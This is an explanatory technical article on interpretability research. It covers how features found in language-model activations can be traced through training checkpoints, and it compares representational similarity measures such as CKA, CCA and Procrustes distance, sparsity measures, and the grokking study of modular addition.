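# Tracking a neural network's internal representations through training to tell learned features from transient artefacts

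## Checkpoints, features and the ways a finding can mislead

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of this research involves looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that accompany a recognisable property of the input, such as a colour word or a quotation mark. Researchers mostly look for features in the finished network. Fewer trace them back through checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, to find out when a feature appeared and whether training contributed to it.

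A case from Pythia-6.9B shows the need for this. EleutherAI, a research group, released this language model for study, and it has 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the model's layer 4 that is active on the word "black". A second language model, given the passages where the pattern was most active, described it as the colour black, often modifying a noun or a product. The description scored 0.993 on a test of whether it picks out the right words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

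Heap and colleagues also searched Pythia-6.9B as it stood before its first training step, when its weights were still random. In layer 4 they found a pattern active on "papers". The describing model explained it as fluently as the "black" pattern, as a word for academic papers, court documents and other printed material. A pattern in layer 12 was active on "trainers". Its description began with people who train others, though one of the top passages was about Asics shoes for sale. Training cannot have produced either pattern. An analyst with only the finished model would probably record the "black" pattern as learned, but could not tell from that model alone whether training had produced it.

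### What training changes and what a checkpoint keeps

A neural network turns input into output through long chains of multiplication and addition, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights start out random. To train a language model, developers have it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how the error depends on every weight and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each round of prediction and adjustment is called a step. In Pythia, a step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and training takes 143,000 steps.

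A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a network's weights after a given training step. Researchers can load it, feed it text and inspect it exactly as they would the finished network, which is the final checkpoint.

What analysts inspect is mostly activations. As text passes through the network, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, and that vector is the token's activation at that layer. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 entries each. In a transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models, the layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

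$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention module, Attn, carries information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Pythia differs from the formula only in computing both modules from $h_{\ell-1}$ in parallel. In either case, the starting vector $h_0$, which the network looks up from the token, remains a term in the sum at every later layer. This suggests how a network with random weights can have a pattern for "papers" in layer 4 and one for "trainers" in layer 12.

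### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and ablation

If each of the 4,096 entries in an activation tracked one property, an analyst could read them off one by one. In practice a single entry often responds to several things that seem to have nothing in common. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents many more features than its activations have entries. Features then cannot all have an entry of their own, or even sit at right angles to one another. They lie along directions that are nearly at right angles, and they interfere little as long as only a few are active at a time. On this picture an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

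$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. Barez and colleagues are careful to call superposition a hypothesis. Entries can respond to several unrelated things even in a network that has room for one feature per entry, and the tools for separating features can return interpretable ones where there is no superposition at all.

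The most common of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained on the first network's activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own vector and adds up the results. Training adjusts the SAE so that this sum matches the original activation as closely as possible. The decoder's vectors form a dictionary, whose entries are called latents. A crosscoder is an SAE with one dictionary for several checkpoints. Heap and colleagues used dictionaries 64 times as long as the activation, which makes 262,144 latents for Pythia-6.9B, and allowed 32 to be active on any one token. The patterns for "black" and "papers" are latents.

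A latent comes with a direction and a list of passages where it is active, but its name is somebody's guess. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity to predict a concept, and they also require that changing the feature changes how the model behaves with respect to that concept. They warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory, so a latent is only a candidate feature until someone has tested it.

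The standard test of whether a model uses a feature is ablation. The researcher sets the latent to zero, which removes its contribution from the residual stream, then runs the remaining layers and measures how much the output changes, for instance by the rise in prediction error. If the output does not change on a wide range of text, the model probably does not use the feature or has a backup for it. The test works only on a model that has already learned something, because an untrained network predicts so badly that removing a part of it can hardly increase the error. For this reason, Heap and colleagues treat one common SAE score, which measures prediction error under this kind of intervention, as meaningful only for trained models.

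### Five verdicts on a finding

A candidate feature can be one of several things, though most people assume it is a learned feature. A feature counts as learned only if training formed or strengthened it, it is present at the final checkpoint, and ablating it changes the output. A latent that appears halfway through training and never affects the output does not qualify, however good its description is.

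An initialisation feature is already detectable in the randomly initialised network. The "papers" latent is one, probably because even a network with random weights gives the token "papers" the same starting vector each time it occurs, and it is useful for an SAE to reserve a latent for a recurring vector. When Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's starting vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, the accuracy of the descriptions fell to near chance. They also argue that random layers preserve the structure. Suppose activations have the form $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and $D$ holds the directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = WDz + \text{noise}$, which is the same sparse list with new directions. In toy experiments they found some evidence that random networks also add sparsity, and they leave open which effect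 is larger.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested, descriptions of latents from the randomised networks scored clearly worse than those from the trained one, and the gap closed only as the models grew. Latents in the trained network also became less tied to a single token in higher layers, while those in the randomised networks stayed tied to one or a few. So a latent for a single word, such as the "black" latent, which is active almost entirely on one token, deserves more suspicion than an abstract one.

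An initialisation feature can also become a learned one. For example, a direction for "black" may exist at step 0 by accident, and training may then strengthen it and build on it. Only the intermediate checkpoints could show this change.

Transient structure is structure that a network really has at some checkpoints but has lost by the last one. A network's behaviour also passes through stages. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier finding that language models begin by predicting words largely from their overall frequency and only gradually shift to using the context. Such a stage can suggest where to look for transient structure, but it doesn't prove that an internal part came and went, because the same part may have acquired a second use.

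A vestigial feature once affected the output and is still present at the end of training, but no longer has a detectable effect. Naomi Saphra, who argues for studying models through their training, gives an example from image classifiers in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some neurons in these networks respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats, and look essential. Yet networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from forming. This shows that a network can do without these neurons, but not that they have no effect in a network that has them. Showing that requires an ablation at the final checkpoint, and calling the neurons vestigial also requires an ablation at an earlier checkpoint that did change the output.

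The last verdict, tool artefact, covers any apparent feature, birth or disappearance that the measuring method created. SAEs may well produce such artefacts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes an SAE's starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If an analyst trains one SAE on a mid-training checkpoint and another on the final checkpoint, a latent in the first may have no counterpart in the second. The model may have lost a feature, but it's also quite possible that the second SAE divided up the same activations differently.

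People sometimes use "transient artefact" for everything on this list except learned features. It is a poor label because an initialisation feature can last to the end of training, a vestigial feature always does, and transient structure is not an artefact. The distinctions matter because each finding calls for a different response. There is no point in searching the training data for the cause of a pattern that was there at step 0. A monitor built on a vestigial feature will keep giving readings that have no bearing on what the model does. Transient structure can explain how training went without explaining the finished model, and a tool artefact is a reason to repeat the measurement.

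### Where the checkpoints come from

To tell these verdicts apart, researchers need the intermediate checkpoints, and for most models nobody outside the developer has them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main exception for small and mid-sized models, a suite in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on a public text collection, the Pile, and once on a version of it without near-duplicates. Every model comes with 154 checkpoints, taken at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step to 143,000. The paper lists 30 checkpoints for GPT-Neo, the suite's nearest rival at the time, and two for Meta's OPT. All the models processed the same data in the same order, and the release includes tools to reconstruct each batch, so researchers can look up the text a model processed between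 two checkpoints where they see a change.

The checkpoint schedule is densest at the very start of training, slightly before most of the changes of interest. van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models up to 410 million parameters begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000, and that the linguistic information in their activations rises quickly from there to about step 10,000. They also cite work that places the formation of several well-studied mechanisms between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Pythia has five checkpoints in that range, 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a structure that formed and disappeared between two of them would go undetected.

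Pythia's second weakness is that each model comes from a single training run, so a feature that appears at step 3,000 may do so in every run or only in that one. PolyPythias, the extension by van der Wal and colleagues, adds nine runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with new random starting weights and newly composed batches. This brings the total to ten runs per size. The new runs follow the same 154-checkpoint schedule as the originals and add about 7,000 checkpoints. Final accuracy was mostly similar across runs, but individual answers differed. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identity. Two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers with sudden spikes in training error.

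To provide so many runs, PolyPythias is limited to small models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, excluded every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. The largest PolyPythias models are the smallest that study could use, so PolyPythias does not suit a researcher who needs both repeated runs and a capable model.

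The main source of checkpoints for larger models is the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. The report on the first generation, *OLMo* (2024), lists more than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2 includes models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the first public checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model comes after a billion tokens of training, out of about 4 trillion in its main stage. Researchers who want an untrained baseline for that model have to make one, for instance by redrawing all the weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, as Heap and colleagues did for Pythia.

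In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the third generation, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and release all the intermediate checkpoints. Base training has three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 first-stage checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,413,814, with some of the last only 1,000 steps apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* sampled about 20 checkpoints per model. Because studies use only a sample, the checkpoints they analyse are often much further apart than those released.

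Ettinger and colleagues also count Apertus, a Swiss public project, among the fully open releases that allow study of intermediate stages. Their comparisons include a 70-billion-parameter version, much larger than any model in Pythia or Olmo 3. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the national supercomputing centre for the project.

Outsiders rarely get intermediate checkpoints of frontier commercial models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, complains that even developers who publish their weights generally publish only the final model. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies which grant some access to a model's internals rarely include intermediate checkpoints, and that they even more rarely show outsiders more than one training run of a large model. An outsider can still randomise an open-weight model's weights to get an untrained baseline, but the checkpoints between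 that baseline and the release are missing. Only the developer can compare a closed model with an untrained baseline.

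## Comparing whole representations between checkpoints

Before looking for any particular feature, an analyst with a set of checkpoints can measure how much each layer changed between them. The usual method is to run the same text through two checkpoints, collect one layer's activations from each, and compute a single similarity score. Repeating this along the training run gives a similarity curve. The method needs no dictionary or labels, so it takes little enough compute to apply to every layer. The difficult part is deciding what should count as similar.

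### Why coordinates do not line up

Each checkpoint yields a table $X$ with one row per token and one column per entry of the activation. Comparing these tables column by column can be misleading because training does not tie a feature to a column, even though each column comes from the same place in the network at every checkpoint. Suppose a feature for "black" lies along column 1 at one checkpoint and along column 2 at a later one, and the next layer's weights have changed to match. The network computes exactly what it did before, but someone comparing column 1 across the two checkpoints could conclude that the feature had vanished.

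Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's activations $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$, and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}$, leaves the output unchanged, since $(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$. One could conclude that a similarity measure should be unaffected by every invertible transformation. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) took roughly this view in *SVCCA*.

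Kornblith and colleagues disagree, and want a measure that is unaffected only by rotations and reflections of the whole space and by uniform rescaling. One reason is a theorem that a measure unaffected by every invertible transformation gives the same result for all representations of full rank if activations have at least as many entries as there are examples. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 entries, so such a measure would be useless on 4,096 tokens or fewer. Their other reason is that scale carries information, because gradient descent fits high-variance directions first, and networks with different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions.

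Scale matters even more when tracing a feature's history. If training makes a feature present at initialisation a hundred times stronger, it stretches the representation along a single direction. This stretch is an invertible transformation, so a measure unaffected by all invertible transformations would show no change.

### From activations to a similarity score

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when comparing brains, because they couldn't match the neurons in one brain to those in another. They developed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares relations between inputs and so doesn't require matching columns. The analyst computes the similarity between each pair of $n$ tokens within checkpoint A and records the results in an $n \times n$ table, then does the same for checkpoint B using the same tokens. The final score, often a correlation between the two tables,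 is high if tokens with similar activations in A also have similar activations in B.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for matching directions instead. It takes the two activation tables $X$ and $Y$, with each column's mean subtracted, and finds the direction in each whose readings correlate most strongly:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw, Yv)$$

It then finds the most correlated pair of directions whose readings are uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until one of the tables has no directions left. The output is a list of correlations between 0 and 1. Their average gives a single score, but it counts a direction with almost no variance as heavily as the dominant one.

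Researchers have tried two remedies for this. Raghu and colleagues put a singular value decomposition in front, which sorts each table's directions by variance. They keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, run CCA on those and average the correlations. This is singular vector CCA, or SVCCA. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, and the result is projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA:

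$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th reading from $X$, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A correlation gets more weight when its direction accounts for more of the original activations. The weights come from only one checkpoint, so swapping the two checkpoints can change the score.

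Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, goes back to pairs of tokens. It is a form of RSA that uses the dot product as the similarity between two tokens. Multiplying the two $n \times n$ tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same number as adding up the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. Dividing by the size of each table puts the score between 0 and 1:

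$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations are the same up to rotation and uniform scaling. Kornblith and colleagues also write the formula in terms of each table's principal directions:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

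The vector $u^X_i$ records how the $i$-th principal direction of $X$ varies over the tokens, scaled to unit length, and $\lambda^X_i$ is proportional to that direction's variance. A match between two directions therefore counts in proportion to the product of their variances. A radial basis function (RBF) version replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance, giving more weight to near neighbours.

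Procrustes distance is the most literal of these measures. It takes the same centred tables, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left over:

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*$$

$Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the analyst first scales both tables to a Frobenius norm of 1, $d^2$ runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for no relation. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites a 1966 paper by Peter Schönemann for the solution.

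### A replaced feature that CKA barely registers

The weighting by variance has a large effect. Suppose, for example, that checkpoint A has two uncorrelated directions at right angles, a strong one with variance 100 and a weak one with variance 1. Checkpoint B keeps the strong direction but replaces the weak one with a new signal, also with variance 1, that is unrelated to anything in A.

In the numerator of CKA, the strong direction matches itself and contributes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. The weak direction and its replacement have no match and contribute nothing. Each square root in the denominator is $\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$, so their product is 10,001. Replacing one of the two features therefore lowers CKA only from 1 to 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, a drop too small to see on a graph with an axis from 0 to 1.

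The other measures give quite different answers for the same pair of checkpoints.

| Measure | Unaffected by | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | Any invertible linear transformation | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | Invertible transformations that leave the kept subspace unchanged | 1 |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling | About 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | About 0.9999 |
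| Squared Procrustes distance, tables scaled to norm 1 | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | About 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 |

SVCCA does worst here because the strong direction alone explains 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so the method discards the weak direction before the comparison. Mean CCA clearly detects the replacement, but it would give the same score of 0.5 if the strong direction had changed instead, whereas CKA would fall to about 0.0001. Procrustes distance is between mean CCA and CKA in its sensitivity to the weak direction. For the actual replacement, it reaches 1% of its maximum, while CKA is only 0.01% below 1, because CKA in effect squares the variances and Procrustes distance does not.

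The features that SAEs find are likely to be on the weak side of this example. A feature that adds an amount $s$ along its direction on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and nothing on the rest, has variance $f(1-f)s^2$. If it is active on one token in a thousand with strength 3, its variance is about 0.009. A latent for a single uncommon word could therefore appear, disappear or change meaning without visibly changing CKA, though replacing many such features at once would change it visibly.

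In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built artificial datasets in which they controlled how hard each feature was to extract. Networks that had learned to report both an easy and a hard feature had representations most like those of networks that used only the easy one. Two networks could therefore have a high similarity score even though one had learned an extra feature.

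### The order in which layers settle

The first well-known finding from these measures was that the layers nearest the input broadly take on their final form first and later layers follow, except for the very top layers. Raghu and colleagues found this in a convolutional and a residual network trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used SVCCA to compare every layer at several points in training with every layer at the end. Morcos and colleagues reported the same bottom-up order in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

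Raghu and colleagues then tested the finding by stopping updates to the lower layers, one after another, while the layers above kept training. This did not harm the networks, and their accuracy on new images seemed to improve. Any further changes to the lower layers were therefore unnecessary for that task. This is better evidence than the similarity scores alone, but it comes from small image classifiers.

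A score can also keep changing after the network's performance has stopped improving. Morcos and colleagues compared checkpoints with the final one and found many canonical correlations still changing at that stage. To see which directions were responsible, they compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training and selected the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the worst-matched soon lost their correlation with the earlier representation. They concluded that the worst-matched directions were probably noise.

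An experiment by Raghu and colleagues supports this reading. In a layer of 512 neurons, they kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and the classifier was almost as accurate as before. But accuracy over a whole test set barely reflects performance on rare inputs, so some of the discarded directions may have mattered for a handful of images.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare each layer of four language models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Across all models and tasks, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. That fits the idea that lower layers settle early, but fine-tuning starts from a network that is already trained, so these results can't establish the order in which the layers formed.

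Studies of how layers settle also need the untrained network as a baseline, because a layer that starts close to its final form will look settled from the beginning. The size of this effect depends on the setting. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two related photograph collections were much more similar to each other in their early layers than to untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen, however, found that their networks were more similar to an untrained network than to ones trained on a different task. The results probably differ because the two photograph collections require similar early processing, while Hermann and Lampinen could make their tasks depend on different properties of the same images.

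### Task separation in OLMo and Apertus checkpoints

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, studied seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 1.0 8B. They measured the distance between each checkpoint's activations on two groups of questions and tracked that distance through training, rather than scoring the similarity between checkpoints.

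The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many academic subjects. Five subjects, such as anatomy and world history, stood for knowledge, and five others, such as formal logic and college mathematics, stood for reasoning. Every checkpoint received the same three blocks of 32 questions per subject. At the last token of each question, the researchers recorded activations in every layer and computed

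$$R = \frac{\|\mu_K - \mu_R\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_K) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_R)}$$

after reducing the activations to the directions that explain 95% of their variance. The numerator is the squared distance between the average knowledge activation and the average reasoning activation. The denominator is the total variance within the two groups. If the averages coincide, $R$ is 0. The last column below gives $R$ for the residual stream, averaged over all 32 layers.

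| Model | Knowledge accuracy, first to last checkpoint | Reasoning accuracy, first to last checkpoint | Average separation $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.283 to 0.585 | 0.279 to 0.460 | 0.275 to 0.156 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 0.260 to 0.621 | 0.254 to 0.433 | 0.252 to 0.323 |

Both models' accuracy began near the chance level of 0.25 and improved a great deal, but the separation between the two kinds of question shrank in OLMo and grew in Apertus. The separation did not change steadily in either model. Between the third and fourth stages of Apertus's training, it fell from 0.306 to 0.255 while accuracy rose on both kinds of question.

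Whether the two groups seemed to become more or less separate also depended on the measure. In OLMo's residual stream, the score of a linear classifier trained to tell them apart rose slightly, from 0.814 to 0.849. Over the same checkpoints, the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups, fell from 0.188 to 0.114.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad draw no general conclusion about training from two runs, one per model, especially since the OLMo checkpoints cover later kinds of training that the Apertus checkpoints don't. They also doubt that the separation reflects a difference between knowing and reasoning. In five finished models, a classifier that used activations did only 0.017 to 0.070 better than one that used the wording of the questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A change in $R$ may therefore reflect vocabulary more than how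 the model arrives at an answer.

To follow a model's structure through training, Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, summarise how a cloud of activations clusters and connects, largely disregarding its scale. They then test whether two such summaries differ by more than random reshuffling would produce. On artificial data, the method distinguished two rings of points from three. The significance test is an advantage over a CKA score alone, which doesn't show how large a difference chance would cause.

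### How reliable the measures are

Since nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, researchers test similarity measures on cases where the right answer seems clear. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. Each layer in one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA.

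This does not refute the bottom-up finding, because Raghu and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same run, which is easier than matching separately trained networks. The gap between the measures also largely disappeared in transformers, where all did reasonably well.

Success at matching layers is weak evidence that a measure detects changes that affect behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested this by checking whether networks that differed more in behaviour also had more distant representations. Some tests deleted important directions from the representations, and others compared networks that differed in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. Procrustes distance did consistently well. CKA failed to track the errors on unfamiliar data, and the paper suggests this may be partly because CKA is insensitive to moderate differences. The worked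 example shows the same insensitivity.

CKA can also change a lot when behaviour does not. Davari and colleagues showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that moving a subset of the activations can shift the score sharply while leaving groups of inputs just as easy to separate. They attributed CKA's sensitivity to outliers to the same cause. The strong direction in the worked example could come from a single outlier. One token in 10,000 with an activation 1,000 times the typical size is enough to give a direction a variance of 100, and agreement on that token would bring CKA to 0.9999.

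Using too little text causes a different error. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that ordinary CKA drifts towards 1 when activations have many more entries than there are examples. By a rough calculation, linear CKA between two unrelated sets of random activations, with $p$ entries of equal variance and $n$ tokens, is about $p/(p+n)$. With 4,096 entries and 4,096 tokens, the score is about 0.5, although the true similarity is zero. Ten times as many tokens lower it to about 0.09. The error is usually smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions. A debiased version of CKA corrects for it.

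The stability of CKA scores also depends on the version used. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed scores on 500 random subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, whereas an RBF version that emphasises near neighbours varied slightly more even with 30,000.

### Reading a similarity curve

A similarity curve is most useful for finding when a layer's representation changes during training. If the score between neighbouring checkpoints drops sharply for one layer and then recovers, that period is worth examining more closely. Some researchers use these curves to choose checkpoints for a crosscoder.

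The spacing of checkpoints alone can produce a drop in similarity between them. Pythia's checkpoints are much denser early in training, so equal drops early and late do not mean equal rates of change. Repeated runs, such as those in PolyPythias, show whether the drop comes at the same point each time. Repeating the comparison with Procrustes distance, and without the tokens with the largest activations, also helps show whether the drop is real.

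Even a real drop in similarity doesn't identify what changed in the representation. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers to recognise one property, such as shape, while colour and texture varied independently of the answer. They fitted simple linear classifiers to the activations from before and after training. The property the network needed had generally become easier to read, and the others, which were often readable in the untrained network, had become harder to read. Both changes make the representation less similar to the original, and a similarity score combines them into one number. The researchers could tell them apart only because they knew which properties to look for.

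Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, also had to choose a property in advance. They fixed 256 random directions before training and measured, at successive checkpoints, how well these predicted which inputs would be difficult for the finished network. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the average share of variation in difficulty that a single direction predicted rose from about 2.8% to 6.4%. In an image classifier, the relation between the directions and difficulty stayed near its initial level. A representation can evidently change a great deal during training without making a given property more accessible.

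A flat curve proves even less, as the worked example shows. A feature can form, change its function or disappear while CKA stays at 0.9999. When CKA does fall, the score does not show which feature caused the drop. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which used CKA to compare 435 pairs of networks trained from 30 random seeds, notes that the score by itself does not show which features two networks share. To find out which feature changed, an analyst has to compare the checkpoints feature by feature.

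## Measuring sparsity over the course of training

An analyst can measure sparsity at a single checkpoint, whereas a similarity score needs two, and can then track it through training. If training concentrates a network's computation in specialised parts, rising sparsity would be a sign of learned features. Something close to this happened in a small network whose algorithm researchers have worked out. The evidence from language models is less clear, partly because researchers use "sparsity" to mean three different properties.

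### Three properties called sparsity

Most often, sparsity means that few units are active on each input. A unit can be a latent or a neuron, which is one entry in the inner layer of an MLP. The usual measure is the L0 count, the number of units with a non-zero activation:

$$L_0(a) = \#\{j : a_j \neq 0\}$$

If eight neurons have activations of 0, 0, 5, 0, 0.01, 0, 2 and 0 on some token, L0, the number of nonzero activations, is 3. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that this count treats a tiny value like a large one, which makes it useless on noisy data. Counting only activations above 0.1 gives 2, but then the result depends on the threshold.

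A feature can also be sparse in the sense that few inputs activate it. Its firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, so a latent active on 4 tokens out of 1,000 has a frequency of 0.004. Entropy also takes the strength of the activations into account. Dividing the latent's activation on each token by its total over all tokens gives shares $p_t$, and

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

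If the four activations are equal, $H$ is 2 bits, which corresponds to $2^2 = 4$ equally strong tokens. If they are 97, 1, 1 and 1, $H$ is about 0.24 bits, or 1.2 tokens, although the firing frequency is the same.

L0 and firing frequency come from the same table of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a row, and firing frequency is the fraction of nonzero entries in a column, so the average L0 equals the sum of the firing frequencies. The same average L0 can occur with very different firing frequencies. Suppose there are four neurons and four tokens. If each token activates a different neuron, L0 is 1 for every token and each neuron fires on a quarter of the tokens. If all four tokens activate the same neuron, L0 is still 1, but that neuron fires on every token and the other three are dead.

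Finally, a computation is sparse if few components carry it. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, measures how unequal the sizes of $N$ components are. With the sizes sorted from $c_{(1)}$, the smallest, to $c_{(N)}$,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes. Four equal components give 0. Sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 7 give 0.45, though L0 is 4 in both cases. Sizes of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give 0.75, the maximum for four components.

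Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One requirement is that multiplying every component's size by the same number should not change the measure. This matters when comparing checkpoints because training often shrinks weights, and a measure based on the plain sum of sizes would count uniform shrinkage as greater sparsity. A high Gini coefficient shows only that a few components are large, so ablation is needed to test whether the network's computation depends on them.

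### A network whose algorithm is known

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

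The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

From the weights of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP modules combine the values for $a$ and $b$ using the addition formulas from trigonometry. If the angles of the two numbers are $\theta$ and $\phi$, one of these formulas is

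$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

The score for each candidate answer $c$ is then roughly a weighted sum of cosines,

$$\mathrm{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency $k$ would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the correct one. At $k=14$, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998. The same answer gets −0.990 at $k=35$, so adding the two cosines clearly separates it from the correct answer. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 distinct frequencies.

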